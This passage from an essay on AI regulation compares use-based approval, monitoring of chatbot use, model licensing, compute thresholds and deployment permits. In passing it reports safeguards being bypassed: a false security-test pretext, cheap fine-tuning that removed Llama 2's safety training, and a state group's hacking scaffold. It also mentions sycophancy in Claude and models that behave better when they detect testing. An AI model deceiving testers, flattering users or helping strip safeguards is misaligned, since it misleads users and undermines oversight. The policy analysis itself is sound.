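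People also used chatbots for familiar kinds of work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials and analysing business data. OpenAI took these categories from a US government database of occupations rather than from what it had learned about chatbots.

Researchers can classify conversations easily, but that is weaker evidence that uses can be foreseen than it seems. Anthropic's nine categories of personal guidance covered 98% of the conversations it studied, but its researchers could draw on earlier research on AI advice when choosing the categories. A program that must give every conversation a label will give one even to a quite new use. The counts therefore show that most use is of familiar kinds, but they could easily miss a strange use with only a few thousand users.

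The shares were much harder to predict. In mid-2024, ChatGPT was a writing and coding tool that people used mostly for work. Two years later, less than a third of messages were about work. Part of the change came from OpenAI's own products. Programmers now have separate coding agents, which these figures exclude, and ChatGPT has become better at making images. A regulator forecasting the shares would also have had to forecast the company's product releases.

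People also use chatbots for more things as they get used to them. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). That measure is cumulative, so it could only go up, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also found that people started with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved to sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. A short trial before release would therefore tend to understate the uses that worry regulators most. If a company gave a new chatbot to 5,000 people for a month, it might see many requests for essays and recipes but hardly any conversations about mental health.

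Some details of how people use AI turn out to be regular once measured. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. and tax questions surge just before the April filing deadline. A regulator couldn't have known this in 2022 but can plan around it now.

### The argument from unforeseeable uses

Harris's complaint suggests an argument against approving uses at all, which runs roughly as follows.

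1. A general-purpose system has more uses than anyone can list in advance.
2. An approval that attaches to uses covers only the uses that somebody has listed.
3. A regime that leaves many uses uncovered can't protect people.
4. So approval has to attach to something other than uses.

Whether anyone can list the uses depends on how specific the list has to be. "Medical questions" is easy to foresee but too vague to test. "Whether to take a double dose of a blood thinner after missing one" is specific enough to test, but there are millions of questions like it. OpenAI similarly objects that FDA's reviewing devices disease by disease could mean demanding evidence for every potential disease, which it calls neither feasible nor necessary. OpenAI has an obvious interest in lighter review, but it is right that nobody could run that many tests. The difficulty is mostly the number of uses and only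 partly a lack of foresight. This supports testing a good sample, as FDA's competency proposal would, and doesn't rule out approving uses.

The claim that an approval covers only listed uses fits the EU's closed list of high-risk uses fairly well, but not OMB's general definition of high-impact AI or an approval that covers all ordinary office work and names only the exceptions.

The claim that gaps make such a regime useless is the weakest part of the argument. Between a fifth and a quarter of American prescriptions are off-label on the main estimates, and hardly anyone concludes that FDA should stop approving drugs for particular conditions. Approval still produces evidence about the listed uses and gives doctors something to compare the others with. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because every off-label prescription involves a licensed doctor who can examine the patient. The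 Quebec results come from a system with that safeguard, and without it the harm from unlisted uses might be much greater. An incomplete list can be worth having when someone competent judges the unlisted uses, as in medicine, but ordinary chatbot users usually have no such person.

Defenders of use-based approval can reply that a regulator only needs to foresee the dangerous uses, since few people would want a review of limericks or packing lists. This reply works well for many harms to the person asking, because medical advice, suicide and legal trouble were all obvious concerns in 2022. The FDA handled thalidomide similarly, identifying a danger and controlling it whatever the drug was for.

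But some dangers are hard to see even when the use is obvious. Anyone could have predicted that people would ask a chatbot about their relationships, and few would have called that use dangerous. Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user too readily. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations that asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude might, for example, tell someone that their partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic then trained its next models to do this less.

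The danger can also depend on who is asking. A nurse and someone in crisis might use identical words to ask about the lethal dose of a common painkiller. A system that relied on a list of dangerous topics would either refuse the nurse or answer the person in crisis. A regulator would do better to test how the system responds when such a question comes with different clues about the person's situation.

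Hidden uses are a more serious problem for the reply. Even if a regulator put network break-ins at the top of its list, an intruder who claimed to be running a security test would still get past it. For this kind of harm, what the model can do and who can access it matter more.

Harris draws a similar line in testimony on openparliament.ca, arguing that the most extreme risks come from the model itself and that rules have to apply to it, while other risks need rules for particular applications. Harris calls the two approaches complementary. That seems right, and it means the hidden-use objection defeats use-based approval only where people have a reason to lie. Someone asking a chatbot how much insulin to take usually has good reason to describe their situation accurately.

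### Finding new uses by monitoring

If nobody can predict what share of a model's use will go to each purpose, and some dangers appear only in use, a regulator could ask companies to monitor what people do with their models and report it. Drug safety monitoring already works this way, using reports from doctors, observational studies and patient registries. AI companies can in some ways do better, because the conversations are on their servers.

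Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how one such tool works. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as what task the person is doing. The tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. Because the clusters come from the conversations instead of a list written beforehand, the tool can find uses that nobody thought to look for. It drops any cluster with too few people. In 2026 Anthropic ran the tool for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR, on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers chose the questions and received only the grouped results.

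A regulator could use counts like these as a trigger, for example by requiring developers to evaluate any health, legal or financial use that reaches a million people a week. Nobody would have to guess those uses in advance. Insulin advice might qualify within months of a launch, and the developer would then have to test how well its chatbot gives it. The drawback is that a million people would be getting the advice before anyone tested it. That is acceptable for recipes and perhaps for tax forms, but much less so for insulin advice, which the regulator could have required developers to evaluate from the start.

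Anthropic warns that the results can also overstate problems, partly because the tool's instructions encourage clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. If the researchers ask Claude what went wrong in every conversation, it will find something wrong in each one. A regulator that didn't know this could easily mistake ordinary conversations for a crisis.

The data also have large gaps. Anthropic's pilot excluded business customers and companies that build products on Claude through its programming interface, so conversations inside an insulin coach or an applicant ranker would not have appeared. OpenAI leaves out business accounts, people who have opted out of letting their data be used for training, and anyone who gives an age under 18, although several lawsuits over chatbots concern teenagers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where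 the developer can't see their conversations.

Even complete records of conversations wouldn't show what happened next. Anthropic can see that 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, but not whether Claude changed anyone's mind. In Quebec, researchers could compare the rates of adverse events for approved and off-label uses because the same records held both the reason for each prescription and its outcome. Nobody can yet calculate a similar rate for chatbot advice on medication. Doing so would mean linking conversations to medical records, which would intrude on privacy far more than counting topics does.

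Counting topics also reduces users' privacy, since software has to read their conversations. Companies try to limit this loss. OpenAI (2026) removes identifying details, publishes figures only for large groups and adds small random errors to the statistics so that nobody can use them to identify an individual. Anthropic gave its clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum size of its clusters substantially.

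Larger minimum cluster sizes protect privacy better but hide rare uses. If twelve people are asking for help with a dangerous pathogen, the tool would drop their cluster as too small. To find them, a company has to scan individual accounts and have staff read some of the conversations it flags. Staff will also read some innocent people's conversations, including ones about painful subjects that people raised because they thought nobody would read them.

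## Approving the model itself

An intruder can get past any approval for a stated use by claiming to be running a security test, and monitoring may expose the lie only after the break-in. Assessors who examine the model before release don't need to know what its users intend. The case for approving models depends on the claims that some dangerous abilities belong to a model whatever people use it for, that assessors can measure those abilities before release, and that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights or a thief has copied them.

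Finding unknown flaws in software is one such ability, since people need it both to repair a system and to break into one. A coding agent is little use for either if its model can't find flaws.

Assessors can test for some of these abilities directly. To test hacking, they give the model software with known flaws and count how many it finds and exploits. They can't ask a model to make a biological weapon, so they ask it questions that experienced virologists find hard, or compare how far beginners get in a harmless laboratory procedure with and without its help.

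Whether a model can be recalled depends on how its developer releases it. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can switch it off. But if it publishes the weights, thousands of people may have copies within a day, on computers that neither the developer nor a regulator can reach.

The argument needs all three claims. If the danger depended entirely on the use, approving uses would be enough. If testers had to release a model to learn what it can do, they would have to rely on monitoring. If developers could always withdraw a faulty model, regulators could wait for the first signs of trouble.

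### The licensing proposals of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI openly supported licensing for the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That July Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the fullest early argument for such licensing. They came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

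"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, describes three problems with frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model they have deployed, and abilities spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation. The paper proposes that experts first write safety standards, covering things like risk assessment before deployment and outside scrutiny. Developers would register with the government and report on their models, so that officials could anticipate developments. A regulator would then enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model or even to train one.

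Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as an option for the riskiest activities only, and warned that it could slow innovation and help large companies shut out smaller ones. They gave this warning even though several of them worked for companies that might have benefited from licensing. Critics at the time still suspected the large developers' motives.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell studied whether drug-style approval would carry over to AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By "approval regulation" they mean a system that demands a minimum of experiments on a product and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They concluded that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly, for several reasons:

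- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a fixed molecule at a fixed dose, while a developer may change a model's weights, instructions and tools every few weeks.
- **Nobody knows the odds.** A drug trial estimates how often a known kind of harm occurs. With frontier AI, experts disagree about which harms are possible at all.
- **The harm can spread.** A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas a stolen or published model can hurt people who have never used it.
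- **Many parties share the work.** One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third run it, so a single applicant can't answer for the whole product.

Harm that spreads makes checking beforehand harder but also more valuable. When work is shared, it is unclear whom to check. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval. They thought better testing methods and experience with milder forms of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

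Legislators mostly chose the milder forms. CSIS describes a political turn away from safety rules, followed by a growing consensus that developers should write and publish their own safety frameworks.

### What Europe requires of the largest models

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties.

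Under EU law, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size, training data, test results and number of users. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, crossing the EU's threshold is therefore sufficient but not necessary for coverage. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives the Commission a cutoff and the Commission can't examine every model that might qualify.

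The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The provider must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights from theft, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

Suppose a developer starts a training run in March, knowing that it will pass 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission that month, finishes training in June, tests the model and releases it in July. If it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it also sends the Commission a report on the model's risks by the release date, or an interim report by then and the full one later. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model, so it approves its own model, as most makers of high-risk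 systems will approve theirs.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The fines have the same upper limit as those for high-risk systems.

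These are strong powers, and a developer that expects the Commission to use them has a reason to be careful before release. But they take effect once the model is on the market. A late order can still work well for a model that runs on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the model for download, the Commission can make it take down the download page, but every existing copy will keep working.

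### When a modified model has a new provider

Companies often modify one another's models, so regulators need to know when the result counts as a new model with a new provider. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if its changes take more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations, so that a third is 2 × 10^25.

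| Who modifies the model | Operations added | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insulin coach's maker, training an adapter on diabetes records | 10^20 | Less than a thousandth of 1% | No |
| A chemistry firm, training it at length on laboratory data | 1.2 × 10^25 | 20% | No |
| A rival developer, continuing the original training | 2.4 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, when the original model has systemic risk, and at a third of 10^23 when it is a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The chemistry firm would be a provider under the first of these limits, but wouldn't be if it knew the true figure.

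The test makes sense as a way to spare small companies. Almost nobody who adapts a model comes near the one-third threshold, and it would be unreasonable for a clinic's software supplier to take on the safety duties of a frontier developer. But the test has gaps. For example, three firms could each add 1.5 × 10^25 operations in turn, leaving the model with 75% more training than the original and no new provider.

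A more serious gap is that small changes can make a model more dangerous. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues used less than $200 of computing to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, whose weights Meta had published. The modified models answered harmful requests that the originals refused. This took a negligible number of operations, so the one-third rule is a reasonable way to identify who has built something new but a poor test of whether someone has made a model more dangerous. The insulin coach's maker could accidentally remove a model's safeguards while training its adapter, and the EU's model rules would still apply only to the original provider.

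### State laws without permission

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to influence rules well beyond the state.

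New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was removed in changes the governor negotiated before signing. Even the June version didn't require developers to get the state's permission before deploying a model. The developer would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have disputed that judgement in court later.

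### The bills in Congress

The federal government already reviews some models before release. An executive order by President Trump set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the White House really decides which models come out, through executive orders and export directives. A company that declines a voluntary review may therefore face consequences. Third Way wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a mandatory process.

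Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of an AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement amounts to a full licensing regime, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. That would still be a large change for developers, because a statute can specify what they have to show and allow them to challenge a refusal.

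The other serious bills would also let the government block a model, but they differ in who does the testing and what a model has to pass.

| Bill | Who examines the model | What it must meet | Who may block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private verifiers with a federal licence | A standard under government control | A court, if a state or federal attorney general asks |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | The federal government |
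| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The conditions for approval before release | The federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards that the government sets | The Commerce Secretary |

MONITOR differs from the rest in what happens if officials do nothing. If a regulator has the power to block but no duty to approve, a model can be released unless the regulator blocks it in time, whereas a licensing regime holds the model back until the regulator approves it. An overworked agency would let dangerous models through if it only had the power to block, and would delay harmless ones if it had to license them.

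The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the clearest trigger. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A company that took a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 would end up with a frontier model. Under the European Commission's one-third test, the same company wouldn't be a provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute. Counting total compute is better at catching a series of modest modifications, but no better at catching the removal of safeguards when that takes little compute.

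Its verifiers would have watched developers continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the bill. The request to a court was the last resort, for a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. A judge would then have had to weigh, perhaps within days, technical evidence about a model that its developer was eager to sell.

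The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills in most respects. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the draft followed about two weeks later. It would have government staff test models before internal and public release, and let CAISI limit how quickly a developer increases its models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models would be released and replaced in that time.

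In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft bill, with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. A statute can have this effect by replacing broad informal powers with narrow formal ones.

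Any bill of this kind has to settle how much a model can change before it needs a new approval. If MONITOR's approval covered only the exact weights that the verifiers tested, a developer would need a new one for every minor update. If it covered a family of models, the developer could make large changes without a new one. FDA's change control plans, which cover expected changes in advance, are a possible middle course. But a drug-dosing app changes in predictable ways, whereas a developer that trains a model further often doesn't know which abilities will improve.

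### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A regulator can't test every model, so it needs a simple way to choose which ones to test. Training compute is easy to measure, hard to fake and roughly known before training starts, and a model's ability tends to rise with it. But according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, compute is only a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules based on such indirect measures tend to drift from their purpose, and companies have a reason to keep their models just below any threshold.

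Critics of rules based on model size often have OpenAI's o1-mini in mind. This small reasoning model, released in September 2024, works through a problem in many steps before answering. It scored 70% on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, while o1-preview, a larger and more expensive model, scored about 45%. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of either model, but a rule that ranked them by size would have put them in the wrong order, at least for mathematics.

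Caputo made a broader version of this argument in January 2025. Laws in several countries were based on the assumption that companies would improve models mainly through ever larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If abilities came increasingly from other methods, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer find them by watching for giant training runs. Laws that count all training compute, such as SB 53, partly address this because the later stages of training now use a lot of compute too, but they don't help with a small model that is very good.

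California's legislators tried two ways of deciding which models to cover in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. To avoid missing dangerous models, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so a small model could have been covered if it performed well enough. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test. To avoid burdening cheap models, it covered only those that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a cost floor like this exempts larger and larger models.

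The best reply to the o1-mini objection is that a trigger only decides which models get examined. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but nobody has to conclude that the model is dangerous. A trigger based on ability would select models more accurately, but somebody would have to test every model to apply it. A numerical line can still miss models that should be examined. The EU combines such a line with a power to designate exceptions, which seems the most sensible approach so far, provided that officials notice the exceptions. Others would base the trigger on how much the company spends on AI instead of on the model.

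President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 training operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The idea of separate thresholds is worth keeping. A model that designs proteins can be dangerous with a thousandth of a chatbot's training computation, so any single threshold will be wrong for some models.

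### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example was phishing. A model that writes a fraudulent email may receive only a request for an ordinary business message, because the fraud is in the link that the criminal adds afterwards. No amount of training would let the model refuse correctly without that information, so defences belong mostly outside the model, such as in email filters.

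They are right about phishing and most everyday harms. Approving the model underneath the applicant ranker wouldn't show whether the ranker treats women fairly at a particular hospital. The FDA similarly wants to test a finished medical product rather than the foundation model.

The objection is weaker for abilities that are rare and dangerous in almost any hands. Whether a model is safe may depend on the context, but whether it lacks a particular ability mostly doesn't. If a model has no useful knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible, it can't help anyone do so, however the request is worded. Assessors can establish that without predicting how the model will be used. On this view, approval of the model would rule out certain harms and leave the others to somebody else.

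Approving the model itself worked reasonably well while models were weak, because an assessor could often show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that people won't be able to make the model use it, based on refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring. Most of those belong to the system or the deployment, so an agency that still called its decision "approval of the model" would be approving the safeguards around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point therefore becomes stronger as models become more capable, although it began as an argument against worrying too much about them.

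A model may also have tendencies, such as deceiving the people who test it, that it would carry into every product. A regulator could hardly look for these one use at a time. But tendencies are harder to measure than abilities, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

### Abilities that come after the test

It is difficult in practice for assessors to measure a model's dangerous abilities before release, because other people can add to its abilities later. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these additions "non-model gains" and describe three main sources.

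A model often does better when it can generate more text while working on a problem, or make many attempts and keep the best answer. With one such technique, a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as much larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Smaller models can therefore come close to the frontier if someone pays for the extra running time.

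**Added tools.** Software around the model, known as a scaffold, can plan tasks, call other programs and divide a job among several copies of the model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software. Criminals and spies can build scaffolds too, and in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one on Anthropic's Claude Code. A scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and once someone publishes its design, anyone can copy it.

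A government could combine a commercial model with classified research or undisclosed software flaws that the developer's testers will never see. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training compute. If that held for a dangerous task, a model trained with 10^23 operations could perform it as well as one trained with 10^26.

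Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, a company that any model approval law would cover. But they want to keep controls on models and add others on systems, companies, agents and cloud providers, because controls on the model alone will probably achieve less over time.

To some extent, testing the model still sets a rough upper limit on what it can do with a scaffold, since a scaffold can't turn a weak model into an expert hacker. Goemans and colleagues accept that simple tools add less as models improve. But complex scaffolds can add more when the underlying model is very good, so the limit is least certain for the models that matter most.

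They suggest that testers would do better to ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, since nobody can establish the most a model can do. An assessor might assume a criminal group with $100,000 and six months, then give its own testers at least that much. An approval on those terms would have a definite meaning. It would also go out of date as running the model gets cheaper and recipes for scaffolds accumulate, so it ought to expire or at least come up for review. Drug approvals seldom need an expiry date for this reason, since a pill doesn't become stronger when people learn more about it.

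Models that keep learning after release would make this worse. Most of today's models have fixed weights, so an assessor can test the same model that people will use. If the weights kept changing, the model in use would soon differ from the one tested.

### Who would run the tests

Some supporters of mandatory checks doubt that anyone can carry them out yet. A piece in the Washington Examiner argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to do the work, because "the tests don't exist yet" and companies competing to verify models would develop them. Approval before release would be premature if there were no tests for a model to pass, but developers and government institutes already test models for hacking and biological knowledge. They still lack an agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release.

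Another limit is CAISI's budget, which Third Way puts at $15 million, too little for systematic assessment. If five developers each released a new version every two months, CAISI would have 30 reviews a year and could spend at most $500,000 on each. If each review took 85 days, as UpDoc's clearance did, about seven would be under way at any time. A determined government could easily afford this many reviews, which would cost far less than FDA's work on drugs and devices and a small fraction of what developers spend on training.

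The small number of developers also affects who should do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) critiques a plan for compulsory evaluation by private assessors, who would have no power to stop a release. It points out that with only about five frontier companies, a government team might be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors that doesn't exist yet. It also warns that a requirement to submit models for evaluation is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The MONITOR Act would depend on independent verifiers, so that industry would need to appear quickly and stay independent of the handful of customers who paid for its work. Schiff himself has argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

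### Published and foreign models

Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to require approval before release but also limits what approval can achieve. A licence binds developers that want to operate in the country that issues it. If a company elsewhere publishes a model with the same abilities, Americans, including criminals, can download it even if an American regulator would have refused to approve it.

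Licensing can still be useful. The best models with published weights have generally been some months behind the best closed ones, and during those months defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws. This delay helps most against harms that people can prepare for, such as attacks on software. It helps less against biological weapons, because a vaccine may take far longer to develop than the delay lasts. Running weaker open models for longer lets them approach the closed ones, which shortens the delay further. Goemans and colleagues think controls on the model largely depend on closed models keeping a lead.

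An approver should ask whether an open model abroad can already do the dangerous thing. If so, refusing the domestic release of an equally capable model mostly hurts honest customers. If the new model would be the first to do it, a refusal could matter a great deal. An unchanged model might therefore deserve refusal in January and approval in July, if an equally capable open model came out in between.

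The form of release matters at least as much. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, check identities and close accounts, and an assessor could reasonably approve a dangerous model because of such safeguards. These measures don't constrain anyone who has a copy of the weights, so an assessor has to judge a model with published weights by what it can do without them. Two developers could therefore submit identical weights even though only one of them should be approved.

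## Approving a deployment

An assessor who would accept a model on its developer's own servers but refuse to let people download the same weights is judging the release more than the model. Some regulators openly judge releases, approving one product for certain people under certain conditions. They can tighten those conditions or withdraw approval without ruling on the technology in general.

### Driverless cars in California

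A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. In its application the company has to define the cars' "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which they will drive themselves, such as the roads, speeds, hours and weather. A company might apply for the surface streets of one city at up to 35 miles an hour, day or night, except in heavy fog. It couldn't then send the same cars, running the same software, onto a motorway without the department's agreement.

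According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for a commercial deployment permit. It has to complete at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are ready.

The test miles have to cover the conditions in which the company wants to operate, so a firm that has only driven in dry suburbs can't use those miles to get a permit for a rainy city centre. However, in draft rules, the California DMV (2025) proposed letting truck makers count up to 200,000 miles from other places if the conditions were comparable and they reported any crashes.

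About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so the department can learn almost nothing about fatal crashes from 50,000 miles without a death. Those miles can expose common faults, such as cars that stop abruptly at roadworks. The department depends on what it learns after granting the permit to find rarer faults.

The California DMV's best-known withdrawal of a permit involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates driverless cars, had allowed Cruise to expand in San Francisco without a limit. The city had objected and asked the commission to set safety requirements first (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023)). In August 2023, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV halved the number of driverless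 cars the company could run in the city, which had been 300 (NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023)).

On 2 October another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it. In its suspension order, the California DMV wrote that the footage Cruise presented ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose the later movement. The department learned of that movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date.

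ITS International's *Cruise 'pauses' driverless operations in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. The DMV had judged the cars unsafe without a driver but acceptable with one, and it could act on that judgement in a day because its permits covered the conditions in which the cars operated. A regulator that approved only the driving software would have had to either ban it or leave it on the road.

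The case also shows how much the department relied on the company for evidence. California's 2026 rules reduce that reliance slightly. According to Inside Global Tech, since 1 July police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Companies must also report more system failures. The Robot Report notes that the DMV now has explicit power to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions, which gives it more options between a warning and a suspension.

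Deployment permits suit driverless cars unusually well. The cars do one job, officials can check the weather they are driving in, and the operator can recall the whole fleet. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is just as easy to withdraw. Its permit could set conditions on who may have an account, which tools the system can use, and how long it may work without a person checking. But no agency can keep a general chatbot's users off a subject as reliably as the DMV can keep cars off a motorway.

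### Filing a service in China

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers to complete a filing before they open a service to the public if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, providers must file the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the generative service with the CAC's provincial office.

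For the second filing, the provider submits a security assessment of its own service, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. China's 2024 technical standard for this assessment is much more specific than most Western rules. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Without the 5% limit, a provider could pass with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

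Despite its name, "filing" works much like a regulator's approval, because a provider has to wait for the authorities to accept it before launch. The approval covers a service offered to the Chinese public. Most of the 31 risks concern the service's output, including subversion of the state, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. Passing is therefore little evidence of whether a coding agent could break into a network.

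A company whose application calls a model from an already filed service through a programming interface has an easier route, registering with the local office instead of going through the national filing. Both kinds of product must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert. The table combines Digital Policy Alert's February figures with those in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The totals for 2024 come from subtracting the year's additions.

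| Cumulative total | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |

Registrations more than quadrupled in 2025, while filings grew about two and a half times. In the first two months of 2026, both grew by nearly the same number.

This two-level system spares the authorities from repeating the full assessment for every product built on the same model. The drawback is that the earlier assessment took place before anyone knew what the new product would be. A homework tutor and an insulin coach could both register using the same filing, although a wrong answer from the insulin coach might kill someone. Any protection for the insulin coach's users would have to come from medical regulation.

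The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer doesn't have to file for an in-house assistant, however capable it is.

### Conditions that developers set for themselves

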